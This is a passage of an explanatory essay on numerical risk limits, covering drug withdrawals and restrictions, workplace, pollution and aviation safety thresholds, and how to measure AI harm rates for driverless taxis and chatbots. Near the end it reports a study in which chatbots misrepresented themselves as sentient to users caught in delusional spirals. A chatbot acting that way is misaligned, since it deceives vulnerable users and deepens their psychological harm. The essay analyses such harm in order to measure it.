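Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. The FDA approved it in February 2000. The company had already seen four cases of ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the bowel. The FDA described these cases as mild to moderate, and they cleared up when the patients stopped the drug.

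Steven Galson, a senior FDA official, later said that the safety database before approval included about 3,000 patients (Institute of Medicine's *Understanding the Benefits and Risks of Pharmaceuticals* (2007)). If all four cases of ischaemic colitis were among them, the rate was about 1 in 750, so the agency already had reason to think it was well within the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

Later cases were much worse. By 10 November 2000 the FDA had received 70 reports of ischaemic colitis or severe complications of constipation, such as a blocked or ruptured bowel. The maker withdrew alosetron on 28 November, after discussing the number and severity of the reactions with the FDA (FDA's *Lotronex Tablets*). Drug Topics' *FDA approves restricted marketing of alosetron* lists 137 people in hospital, 45 major operations and four deaths.

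FDA's current *Highlights of Prescribing Information* lists the rate of ischaemic colitis in trials as 2 per 1,000 women over three months (95% interval 1 to 3) and 3 per 1,000 over six months (1 to 4). Both rates are compatible with four cases in 3,000. The more important discovery after approval was probably how much harm a case could do. Greater harm per case lowers the break-even rate even if the rate of cases stays the same.

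Many patients wanted the drug back, and it returned in June 2002 for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* describes a restricted distribution programme. Under later rules, doctors had to take training and enrol, and each patient signed a form acknowledging the risks. Suppose a case of ischaemic colitis causes an average loss of 2 QALYs, including the rare deaths. At 3 cases per 1,000 patients, the average loss per patient is 0.006 QALYs, or about two days of full health. A woman with occasional discomfort might not gain that much from six months on the drug, but one who can't leave home because she needs to be near a bathroom could easily gain ten times as much.

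It is less clear that the restrictions made the drug safer for the women who took it. *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, compared 85 reports of ischaemic colitis among 275,000 patients before the withdrawal with eight among 9,365 after the return, a rise from 0.31 to 0.85 per 1,000. The rise is weak evidence of greater danger, because both figures are far below the rate in trials and doctors in a special safety programme are probably more likely to report a case.

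*A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety* (Tong, Nicandro and colleagues, 2013) found 29 probable or possible cases of ischaemic colitis from November 2002 to the end of 2011, or 1.03 per 1,000 patient-years. That rate stayed about the same throughout, while complications of constipation became less common, with an overall rate of 0.25 per 1,000 patient-years. Tong and colleagues credit the programme with the decline in reactions and serious outcomes. This is plausible for constipation, because a woman who becomes constipated can stop the drug before it harms her, whereas ischaemic colitis can begin without warning.

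The FDA made the training voluntary in 2016 and ended the programme in 2023. It had seen no increase in severe outcomes since 2016, and the rate of ischaemic colitis in the Sentinel database still matched the labeling. The agency also expected use to stay low because patients now had other treatments. Those treatments helped to justify lifting the restrictions, though better alternatives can also be a reason to remove a risky drug.

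### Natalizumab: an average that hid very different risks

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis that reduced relapses by about two thirds in its main trial. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but its makers suspended sales in February 2005 after patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. The JC virus, which most carriers never notice, causes PML.

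Investigators then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials. They confirmed three cases, two of them fatal, and estimated a rate of 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months, with a 95% interval from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 360. Sales resumed in the United States in mid-2006 under a mandatory programme. The drug was no safer than it had been at the suspension, but the FDA now had an upper bound on the risk to weigh against a large benefit.

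As more patients took natalizumab for several years, the overall rate of PML rose. Gary Bloomgren and colleagues counted 212 cases among about 99,600 patients by early 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000. About a fifth of the patients with PML had died. By then, researchers had identified three risk factors: antibodies to the JC virus, longer treatment, and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. The table gives Bloomgren and colleagues' estimates.

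| Antibodies to the virus | Months of treatment | Earlier immunosuppressants | PML cases per 1,000 patients | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | any | either | 0.09 or fewer | 1 in 11,000 or less |
| Yes | 1 to 24 | no | 0.56 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Yes | 1 to 24 | yes | 1.6 | 1 in 600 |
| Yes | 25 to 48 | no | 4.6 | 1 in 220 |
| Yes | 25 to 48 | yes | 11.1 | 1 in 90 |

The highest risk is more than 100 times the lowest, and hardly any patient faces the average. Doctors can keep patients without antibodies on the drug and repeat the blood test in case they catch the virus later. Patients who have antibodies can switch to another treatment before the third year.

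An invented example shows how much such a division can help. Suppose a drug kills 1 in 1,000 users on average, each death loses 30 QALYs, and the average benefit per user is 0.02 QALYs. The break-even death rate is 1 in 1,500, so the drug does more harm than good. But the users might fall into two equal groups, one with a death rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other with a rate of 19 in 10,000. For 10,000 patients, the choices compare as follows.

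| Who takes the drug | Expected deaths | Benefit | Loss from deaths | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 200 QALYs | 300 QALYs | −100 QALYs |
| The 5,000 at high risk | 9.5 | 100 QALYs | 285 QALYs | −185 QALYs |
| The 5,000 at low risk | 0.5 | 100 QALYs | 15 QALYs | +85 QALYs |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that knew only the average would have to refuse the drug, but with a reliable test it could approve the drug for half the patients. Even if the test wrongly cleared a tenth of the high-risk group, so that another 500 people took the drug, the net gain would still be about 67 QALYs, down from 85.

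It is harder to know that the low-risk group really is at low risk. Each group needs its own estimate, and splitting a trial of 3,000 people in half leaves only 1,500 in each group. If none of the 1,500 died, the upper bound on the death rate would still be 1 in 500, three times the break-even rate. Researchers who search dozens of patient characteristics will also find some group that escaped harm by luck, so they should confirm the division in new patients. The evidence for dividing natalizumab patients is unusually strong because the virus causes the disease, and all 54 patients with blood samples from before their diagnosis had tested positive for antibodies.

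### Clozapine: preventing the deaths

The antipsychotic clozapine can cause agranulocytosis, which leaves patients with almost no defence against infection. In 1975, doctors in Finland reported a cluster of cases, about half of them fatal, and several countries withdrew the drug or halted its introduction. Interest revived after a 1988 trial in people with schizophrenia who had not responded to other drugs. In that trial, 30% of those on clozapine improved, compared with 4% on an older antipsychotic. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests, which usually detect a falling white cell count in time for doctors to stop the drug.

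The reaction stayed fairly common. Among 11,555 American patients followed in the early 1990s, 0.8% developed agranulocytosis within a year, or 1 in 125, mostly in the first three months. But only two of the 73 patients who developed it died. A larger count for 1990 to 1994 recorded 382 cases and 12 deaths among 99,502 patients, or 1 death in about 8,300. Based on earlier experience, the researchers would have expected 149 deaths without the monitoring system, or 1 in about 670. The difference is large, though the comparison with past patients is rough because hospitals had also become better at treating infections.

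Pharmacists could not dispense clozapine without a recent blood count, so a missed test or a paperwork error could interrupt treatment and bring on a relapse. The monitoring also led many doctors to avoid the drug altogether. In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that the REMS programme's reporting requirements were no longer necessary. In February 2025 the agency said it no longer expected doctors, pharmacists and patients to take part, and it formally ended the programme that June. The boxed warning remains, and the FDA still recommends the blood tests.

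The FDA judged that doctors would do most of the testing without being required to, and that the programme now kept too many people from a drug they needed. It did not decide that agranulocytosis had become rare or harmless. Whether its judgment was right depends on how many doctors keep testing. If deaths from agranulocytosis rise while few additional patients start clozapine, the agency would have reason to reconsider.

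### The AstraZeneca vaccine: an unacceptable rate of 1 in 90,000

In spring 2021, regulators linked AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine to blood clots combined with a low platelet count. By the end of March, Britain had 79 reported cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses, or roughly 1 case per 250,000 doses. Although this rate was far below the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, British advisers recommended on 7 April that healthy people under 30 receive a different vaccine if one was available.

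The Winton Centre at Cambridge University, which studies how to communicate risk, had compared the clots with the intensive care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. These are its figures for a time when few people were catching the virus.

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented per 100,000 | Serious clots caused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 to 39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
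| 60 to 69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

The risk of a clot is about five times higher for people in their twenties than for those in their sixties, and the benefit is almost 18 times lower. When the virus was spreading ten times as fast, the vaccine would have prevented 6.9 intensive care admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties, and its benefit would have clearly outweighed the risk. The comparison understates the vaccine's benefit because it leaves out deaths outside intensive care, long illness and any protection for other people.

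Britain could be cautious because it also had the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which did not carry this risk. In May the advisers raised the age limit to 40, citing falling infections and the supply of alternatives. Germany had already chosen a limit of 60, and Denmark stopped using the vaccine completely. A country with a severe outbreak and no other vaccine would have had good reason to give it to young adults.

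### A numerical limit for diabetes drugs

In December 2008 the FDA set a numerical limit on cardiovascular risk for new type 2 diabetes drugs. Nissen and Wolski's pooled analysis had linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks the year before, and the agency worried that other diabetes drugs might lower blood sugar while damaging the heart. It asked drug makers to estimate a risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The limit applied to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio.

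| Upper confidence bound | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needed more data, usually from a large trial, before approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a trial afterwards to bring the bound below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA could approve the drug, generally without a further cardiovascular trial |

The upper bound is roughly the estimated ratio multiplied by e^(3.92/√*d*), where *d* is the total number of cardiovascular events in two groups of equal size. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a company needs about 122 events to have a 90% chance of an upper bound below 1.8, and about 611 for one below 1.3. At 2 events per 100 patients a year, 611 events would take about 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 patients followed for three years.

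Because the limits applied to the upper bound, the estimate itself had to be much lower. It could be no higher than about 1.26 with 122 events, or about 1.11 with 611 events. A company with a small trial could therefore fail even if its drug was safe, which gave it a reason to collect more data.

The extra harm that a ratio of 1.3 permits depends on the background rate. If 2 in 100 patients would have an event each year anyway, the ratio allows 1 extra event a year per 170 patients or so, compared with 1 per 670 or so if the background rate is 5 in 1,000.

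The resulting trials were reassuring, and some showed a benefit. Saxagliptin had a ratio of 1.00 among 16,492 patients, with an upper bound of 1.12. Empagliflozin and liraglutide reduced cardiovascular events by about 13% to 14%, and doctors now prescribe drugs of both kinds partly to protect the heart. But the saxagliptin trial also showed the weakness of setting a limit on a single outcome. Heart failure put 3.5% of patients on the drug in hospital, against 2.8% on placebo, an excess of about 1 in 140. The ratio did not include heart failure, so the drug easily met the limit, though the FDA later added a warning.

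By 2020, none of the completed trials had found that a new diabetes drug raised the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. Critics argued that companies were spending large sums to rule out a danger that had not appeared, while supporters could point to the unexpected benefits. In 2018, FDA advisers had voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed asking for broader experience instead: at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with 1,500 patients treated for a year or more, and minimum numbers of older patients and people with heart or kidney disease.

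The new approach should catch a wider variety of harms, but it measures cardiovascular risk less precisely. If the comparison group is the same size and 1 in 100 patients has a cardiovascular event each year, there would be about 80 events in all. A harmless drug would then typically have an upper bound of about 1.55, which is below the old limit of 1.8 but above the 1.3 limit.

The limits may have been useful despite the clean record, because companies may have abandoned drugs that they expected to fail. The better argument for change is that the FDA had learned more about these drugs and no longer had the same reason to suspect every new one.

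### Two decisions from 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The FDA approved it in 2023 for children aged four and five who could walk, and in 2024 extended the approval to older patients and to patients who could not walk. In 2025, two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. By then more than 800 people had received the therapy, so fewer than 1 in 400 had died this way. The rate was several times higher among the minority who could not walk.

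In July 2025 the maker, Sarepta, paused all shipments at the FDA's request, and a week later the agency let it resume supplying patients who could walk. In November the FDA restricted the approval to patients aged four and older who could walk, and added a boxed warning about liver failure. Two deaths are very little evidence for treating the two groups differently, but the evidence of benefit was also weakest for patients who could not walk, and nobody can stop a gene therapy once it has been given.

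The FDA was stricter with Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and lasting joint pain. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, and some older recipients became seriously ill with symptoms like those of the disease. In May 2025, US authorities recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over, and the European Medicines Agency temporarily restricted its use in those aged 65 and over.

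European regulators lifted their age restriction in July, advising doctors to use the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant. The FDA ended its pause in early August but suspended the licence on 22 August, citing further serious cases. Differences in the vaccine's benefit may partly explain the different decisions. Chikungunya rarely spreads in the mainland United States, where the vaccine was mainly for travellers, whereas the French island of Réunion had just had a large and deadly outbreak.

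## Fixed numerical risk limits outside medicine

Drug regulators weigh each product's benefits against its harms, but the authorities responsible for factories, air pollution and aircraft have often set a numerical ceiling in advance. A ceiling gives companies a known target. It can also protect people who bear a risk without sharing the benefit, because a large gain for others doesn't automatically justify the risk to them. But the reasoning used to choose the best-known ceilings is fairly rough.

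### Britain's limits for workers and the public

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. He recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publish guidance on tolerable risk. HSE responded in February 1988 with a document comparing nuclear risks with other risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry.

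| Yearly risk of death | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below about 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |

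HSE based the limit for workers on the most dangerous ordinary jobs, in which about 1 person in 1,000 died each year. It made the limit for the public ten times stricter because others impose the risk on them. The lowest figure is tiny compared with the chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

These arguments rest on the risks people already tolerate, and HSE treats the numbers as guidelines. A company also has to do more than stay below the ceiling to satisfy HSE. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

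Costs and benefits still matter when a risk is below the ceiling. Suppose a guard rail would lower the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. If the rail costs £10,000 a year, that is £1 million per death prevented, about the value HSE placed on preventing a death in 2001, so the employer should install it. If the rail cost £1 million a year, the employer could probably refuse.

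Regulators can also turn a limit on deaths into a limit on something easier to measure, such as radiation dose. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* gives an example from radiation at work. On 1977 estimates, a dose of 50 millisieverts in a year would give about 1 worker in 1,600 a fatal cancer. Because this was below 1 in 1,000, Britain made 50 millisieverts a year its legal limit in 1985. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection roughly tripled its estimate of the cancer risk, to about 1 death in 500 workers at that dose, so keeping the risk below 1 in 1,000 required a lower dose. The Commission recommended an average limit of 20 millisieverts a year, or about 1 death in 1,250.

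### Benzene at work and in the air

Benzene, a chemical in petrol and many industrial processes, causes leukaemia. In the late 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to lower the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. An appeals court rejected the rule, holding that the law did not let OSHA pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs", according to the opinion on FindLaw.

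In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the result. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that benzene at 10 parts per million probably posed a significant risk. OSHA had instead relied on a general policy that industry must prove a safe level for any substance that causes cancer. ELR's case summary, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), describes the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million as sketchy.

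Stevens gave two examples to illustrate what counts as a "significant" risk. A 1 in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour to be significant. He did not derive either figure, and they differ by a factor of a million. OSHA nevertheless adopted 1 in 1,000 as a benchmark for the risk over a 45-year working life.

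In its 1987 risk assessment, OSHA estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. At 1 part per million it expected 10 per 1,000, still ten times the benchmark, but it judged that industry could not feasibly go lower. If those estimates were right, the demand for better evidence had kept a very dangerous limit in force for seven more years.

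The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) benzene rules, by contrast, protect people who live near industrial plants. In 1987 a federal court ruled that the agency had to decide what risk was acceptable based on health alone, and could consider costs only afterward, when choosing a standard with an "ample margin of safety". The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the benzene rules were the EPA's first attempt to comply.

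The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) combined four ways of defining acceptable risk that the agency had considered: case-by-case judgement, a limit of one cancer case a year, and individual risk limits of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The agency would normally presume that a cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. When setting the final standard, it would also try to keep the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

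The court had told EPA to judge "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live", so the agency surveyed everyday dangers and found lifetime risks of premature death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. EPA argued that 1 in 10,000 lay within this range, was lower than many common risks and matched many of its earlier decisions. But a range that wide would have supported almost any limit, and the survey led EPA to conclude that no single factor determines whether a risk is acceptable. The agency said its benchmark was not "a rigid line". It might reject an individual risk below 1 in 10,000 if very many people were exposed, or if other health evidence supported doing so.

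The 1 in a million figure has an even less exact origin. Econlib, an economics website, traces it to the FDA's search for a number that was essentially zero.

EPA did not push every risk as low as possible, and its decision on plants making ethylbenzene and styrene shows why. The plants' most exposed neighbour faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 50,000, and EPA expected the plants to cause about one cancer case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost about $200,000 a year and reduced emissions by less than 1%. EPA did not require them, because they would have cost more than $6 billion per cancer prevented.

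### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft makers work to a much smaller number, which some researchers propose to copy for AI. The reasoning behind it appears in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. In the 1960s, British officials preparing to certify the supersonic airliner Concorde reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents occurred about once in a million flight hours.
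2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, so such faults should cause fewer than 1 accident in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft might have about 100 different system failures that could destroy it. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them 1 in a billion.

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different history: system faults were already causing 4 accidents per 10 million hours, and the target of 1 per 10 million was meant as an improvement. In both accounts, the target was based on the existing accident record, and the figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because experience with them, combined with good design, has been acceptable.

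The limit also depends on how bad the failure is. The FAA allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a few people about once in 10 million. A single limit on "serious" harm would treat both the same.

No manufacturer could confirm the strictest limit by flying aircraft, because the rule of three would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 in 1,000 of each system's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a fire, both will fail together at least once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit.

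For this reason the FAA does not accept the calculation alone. It generally forbids any design in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however improbable that failure seems. For systems too complex to test in every state, it relies partly on checks of how engineers specified, built and verified them. It also considers the errors of pilots and mechanics infeasible to quantify.

The FAA warns that the limits are not targets for the accident rate. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they would fly 75 million hours in total. Over that time, a type of failure with a rate exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of occurring. With 100 such types of failure, we would expect seven or eight crashes.

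### Converting the limits to the same units

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is far looser than a limit of 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime. If the yearly risk *p* stays constant, the risk over *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

which is close to *t* × *p* when the result is small. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore becomes about 1 in 250 over 40 years. The table converts each limit. For aviation it uses the allowance for all system failures together, and assumes that a passenger flies 20 hours a year and that every such accident kills everyone on board.

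| Limit | As stated | Per year | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million | 1 in 25,000 |
| OSHA benchmark | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| EPA benchmark | 1 in 10,000 over 70 years | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 17,500 |
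| EPA goal | 1 in a million over 70 years | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1.75 million |
| Aviation, all system failures | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

HSE and EPA both use 1 in 10,000 for the public, but EPA's version is 70 times stricter. Under the limit of 1 in a billion, our passenger's total risk from all 100 failures is similar to EPA's benchmark.

Even after this conversion, the limits differ because HSE counts deaths and EPA counts cancers, some of which patients survive. EPA's figure is also deliberately pessimistic because it assumes someone spends 70 years at the most polluted spot, which hardly anyone does. The Open University explains in teaching material on risk that a one-in-a-million estimate made this way is an upper bound, and that the true risk may be much lower or even zero.

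The choice of limit would matter for drugs too. Users of the epilepsy drug felbamate have a yearly risk of dying of aplastic anaemia of between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 7,000. HSE's limit for the public falls within that range, but the risk is 28 to 100 times EPA's benchmark.

### Starr on voluntary risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr offered an explanation for why people tolerate such different risks. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies by trial and error, and that accident statistics would therefore show what that balance was. He estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each large power station, and used this figure as a standard for judging nuclear power.

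Starr compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefit in money. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable.

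His assumption is open to doubt, because people may tolerate a danger only because they don't know about it or can't escape it. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a commentary on Starr, mentions surveys as another way to find out what society will accept. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues ran such a survey in 1978, and their participants thought many existing risks were too high. They tolerated more risk from activities they considered beneficial, but voluntariness was only one of several features that mattered.

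The factor of 1,000 is also hard to interpret. Skiers may get more enjoyment from the sport than its price reflects, so part of what Starr attributed to free choice could be unmeasured benefit. Voluntary risks also do not necessarily deserve less attention. *Risk Within Reason*, an article on how society manages danger, argues that too little effort goes into reducing voluntary risks such as those from driving and diet.

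### Fischhoff on choosing between options

Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that there is no single acceptable level of risk, because people choose between courses of action and accept a risk only as part of the one they choose. For example, the same driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, but on another evening avoid drunk drivers by delaying the trip home until well after the bars have closed.

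He therefore objects to a limit that ignores what the exposed person gains. EPA's rule treats a worker who chose to live beside a plant for the cheap housing and short commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. He also rejects simply adding up society's benefits and costs, because a few people could suffer badly for everyone else's gain. He proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Those benefits can include compensation, provided the people who would otherwise lose out actually receive it.

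Taken literally, this would give every exposed person a veto, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody could interview everyone a pollutant might reach. He suggests studying which trade-offs most people would accept and treating the result as a default that others can challenge. A technology that failed the test would need better terms or a good reason for an exception. This compromise is sensible, but it gives people with unusual needs or fears less protection.

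### Patients and bystanders

Patients who take a drug knowing its risks and able to refuse it have accepted those risks voluntarily, so Starr's argument implies that their limit should be much higher than the limit for pollution. Fischhoff's argument implies that there should be no fixed limit and that the drug should be compared with the other treatments instead. For the highest-risk group on the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, the earlier figures imply a yearly risk of death from brain infection of about 1 in 900, slightly above HSE's limit for workers. A patient whose disease is rapidly getting worse might still reasonably choose the drug, but one with a good alternative probably should not.

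Both arguments apply only to risks the patient knows about. People who took the painkiller rofecoxib before its effect on the heart became clear chose pain relief without knowingly accepting that danger. Infants do not choose to be vaccinated, though they do benefit.

Workers fall in between, since regulators presume they will accept higher risks in exchange for an income, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. This presumption is weaker for someone who can't find another job.

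A bystander may have no benefit and no chance to refuse. The break-even rate, *b*/*h*, is then zero, so by Fischhoff's standard any uncompensated risk is too much. No factory or road could meet that standard exactly, but a low limit on risk comes close to it. If a death loses 30 QALYs, a bystander exposed to a risk of 1 in 1 million loses an average of about 16 minutes of healthy life, which a slightly better local bus service could easily make up for. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the average loss is about 26 hours, and HSE's limit allows a neighbour to lose that much every year.

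The FDA sets no general numerical limit on drug risks to patients. But when farmers give animals a drug that can cause cancer, the agency allows residues in meat only up to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, because the people who eat the meat are not being treated with the drug and cannot tell it is there.

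## Measuring the rate of serious harm from AI systems in use

To tell whether an AI system exceeds a limit such as 1 in 10,000, we have to measure how often it harms people. The table lists the components of a drug's rate of harm, with possible counterparts for driverless taxis and chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| Part of the rate | Drug | Driverless taxi | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Liver failure | A crash that injures someone | A worsening delusion, a suicide attempt |
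| Severity | Death, hospital care, lasting disability | Death or incapacitating injury in a police report | The same outcomes as for a drug, but away from the chat |
| Denominator | Patients or person-years | Miles | Users, conversations or messages |
| Time window | Length of treatment | The period in which the cars drove those miles | A single chat, a week, or years of use |
| Cause | Comparison with placebo | Comparison with human drivers | Hard to separate from an existing illness |
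| Background rate | Patients on placebo | Human drivers on similar streets | Similar people who do not use the chatbot |

Taxis are the easier case, because distance is an obvious denominator and human drivers are an obvious comparison group.

### Crashes per million miles

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

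| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figures in the first row imply about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so small a count, the upper end of the 95% interval is only about 9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

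These rates can be converted into a risk per person, the form used for drugs. Someone who travels 2,500 miles a year in Waymo's taxis has a yearly risk of about 1 in 600 of being in a crash that injures anybody, and about 1 in 36,000 of being in a serious one. With average human drivers on the same streets, the risks would be about 1 in 110 and 1 in 1,900, both within the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

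Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. In drug-safety terms they are adverse events, but many may not be adverse reactions, which are harms caused by the drug. This does not bias the comparison, because the human rate also includes crashes that somebody else caused. The excess risk is about −0.2 serious crashes per million miles, or 0.2 fewer than for human drivers, and calculating it doesn't require assigning blame for individual crashes.

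The result depends on choosing the right background rate. On the streets compared, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo takes its human rates from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most.

The two groups also report crashes differently. Waymo has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, about every crash with an alleged injury, whereas human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, which changes the estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, so the 95% may slightly understate the difference.

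Crash rates are comparable only if they count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate would make its taxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

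Waymo did the analysis itself, although anyone can download the data and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its staff. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see limits in the data, including that the taxis drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities has much snow. The human comparison group also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, which makes it easier to beat. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that addresses the objection about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

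Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Even if its taxis had never been in a fatal crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one per 90 million miles, only slightly below the US rate of roughly one road death per 80 million. An update can also suddenly make an AI system safer or more dangerous, whereas a drug usually keeps the same formula for decades. All versions of Waymo's software combined have had only about three serious crashes, too few to say much about any particular version.

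### Users, conversations or messages

Car crash rates can be measured per mile, but chatbots have no unit that works as well. In a hypothetical week, a million people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot, each 20 messages long. A thousand of these people reach a crisis, and each reveals it in a single message. The same thousand people give a rate of 1 in 1,000 users, 1 in 10,000 conversations or 1 in 200,000 messages.

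A company could also meet a limit on harm per conversation without making anyone safer. If the same million people had 20 million conversations instead of 10 million, and the extra ones were all about recipes, the rate per conversation would halve, but just as many people would be harmed.

The best unit for measuring the rate depends on how the harm arises. A wrong answer about a medicine's dose can injure someone after one short exchange, so it is reasonable to measure harm per conversation. For AI agents, which carry out work such as paying bills or changing files, measuring harm per task may be better, although tasks can take anywhere from ten seconds to all day.

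Delusions seem to develop more slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who develop delusions or reach a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Some lose sleep or withdraw from other people even though no single message looks unsafe. Counting dangerous messages would miss this harm, so researchers would have to follow users for months.

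A small group of heavy users can also dominate a count of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They and the chatbots had exchanged 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. These percentages help explain how such conversations go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many users have them, because everyone in the study had reported harm. These people would add 19 cases to a count of users but many thousands to a count of messages.

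### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

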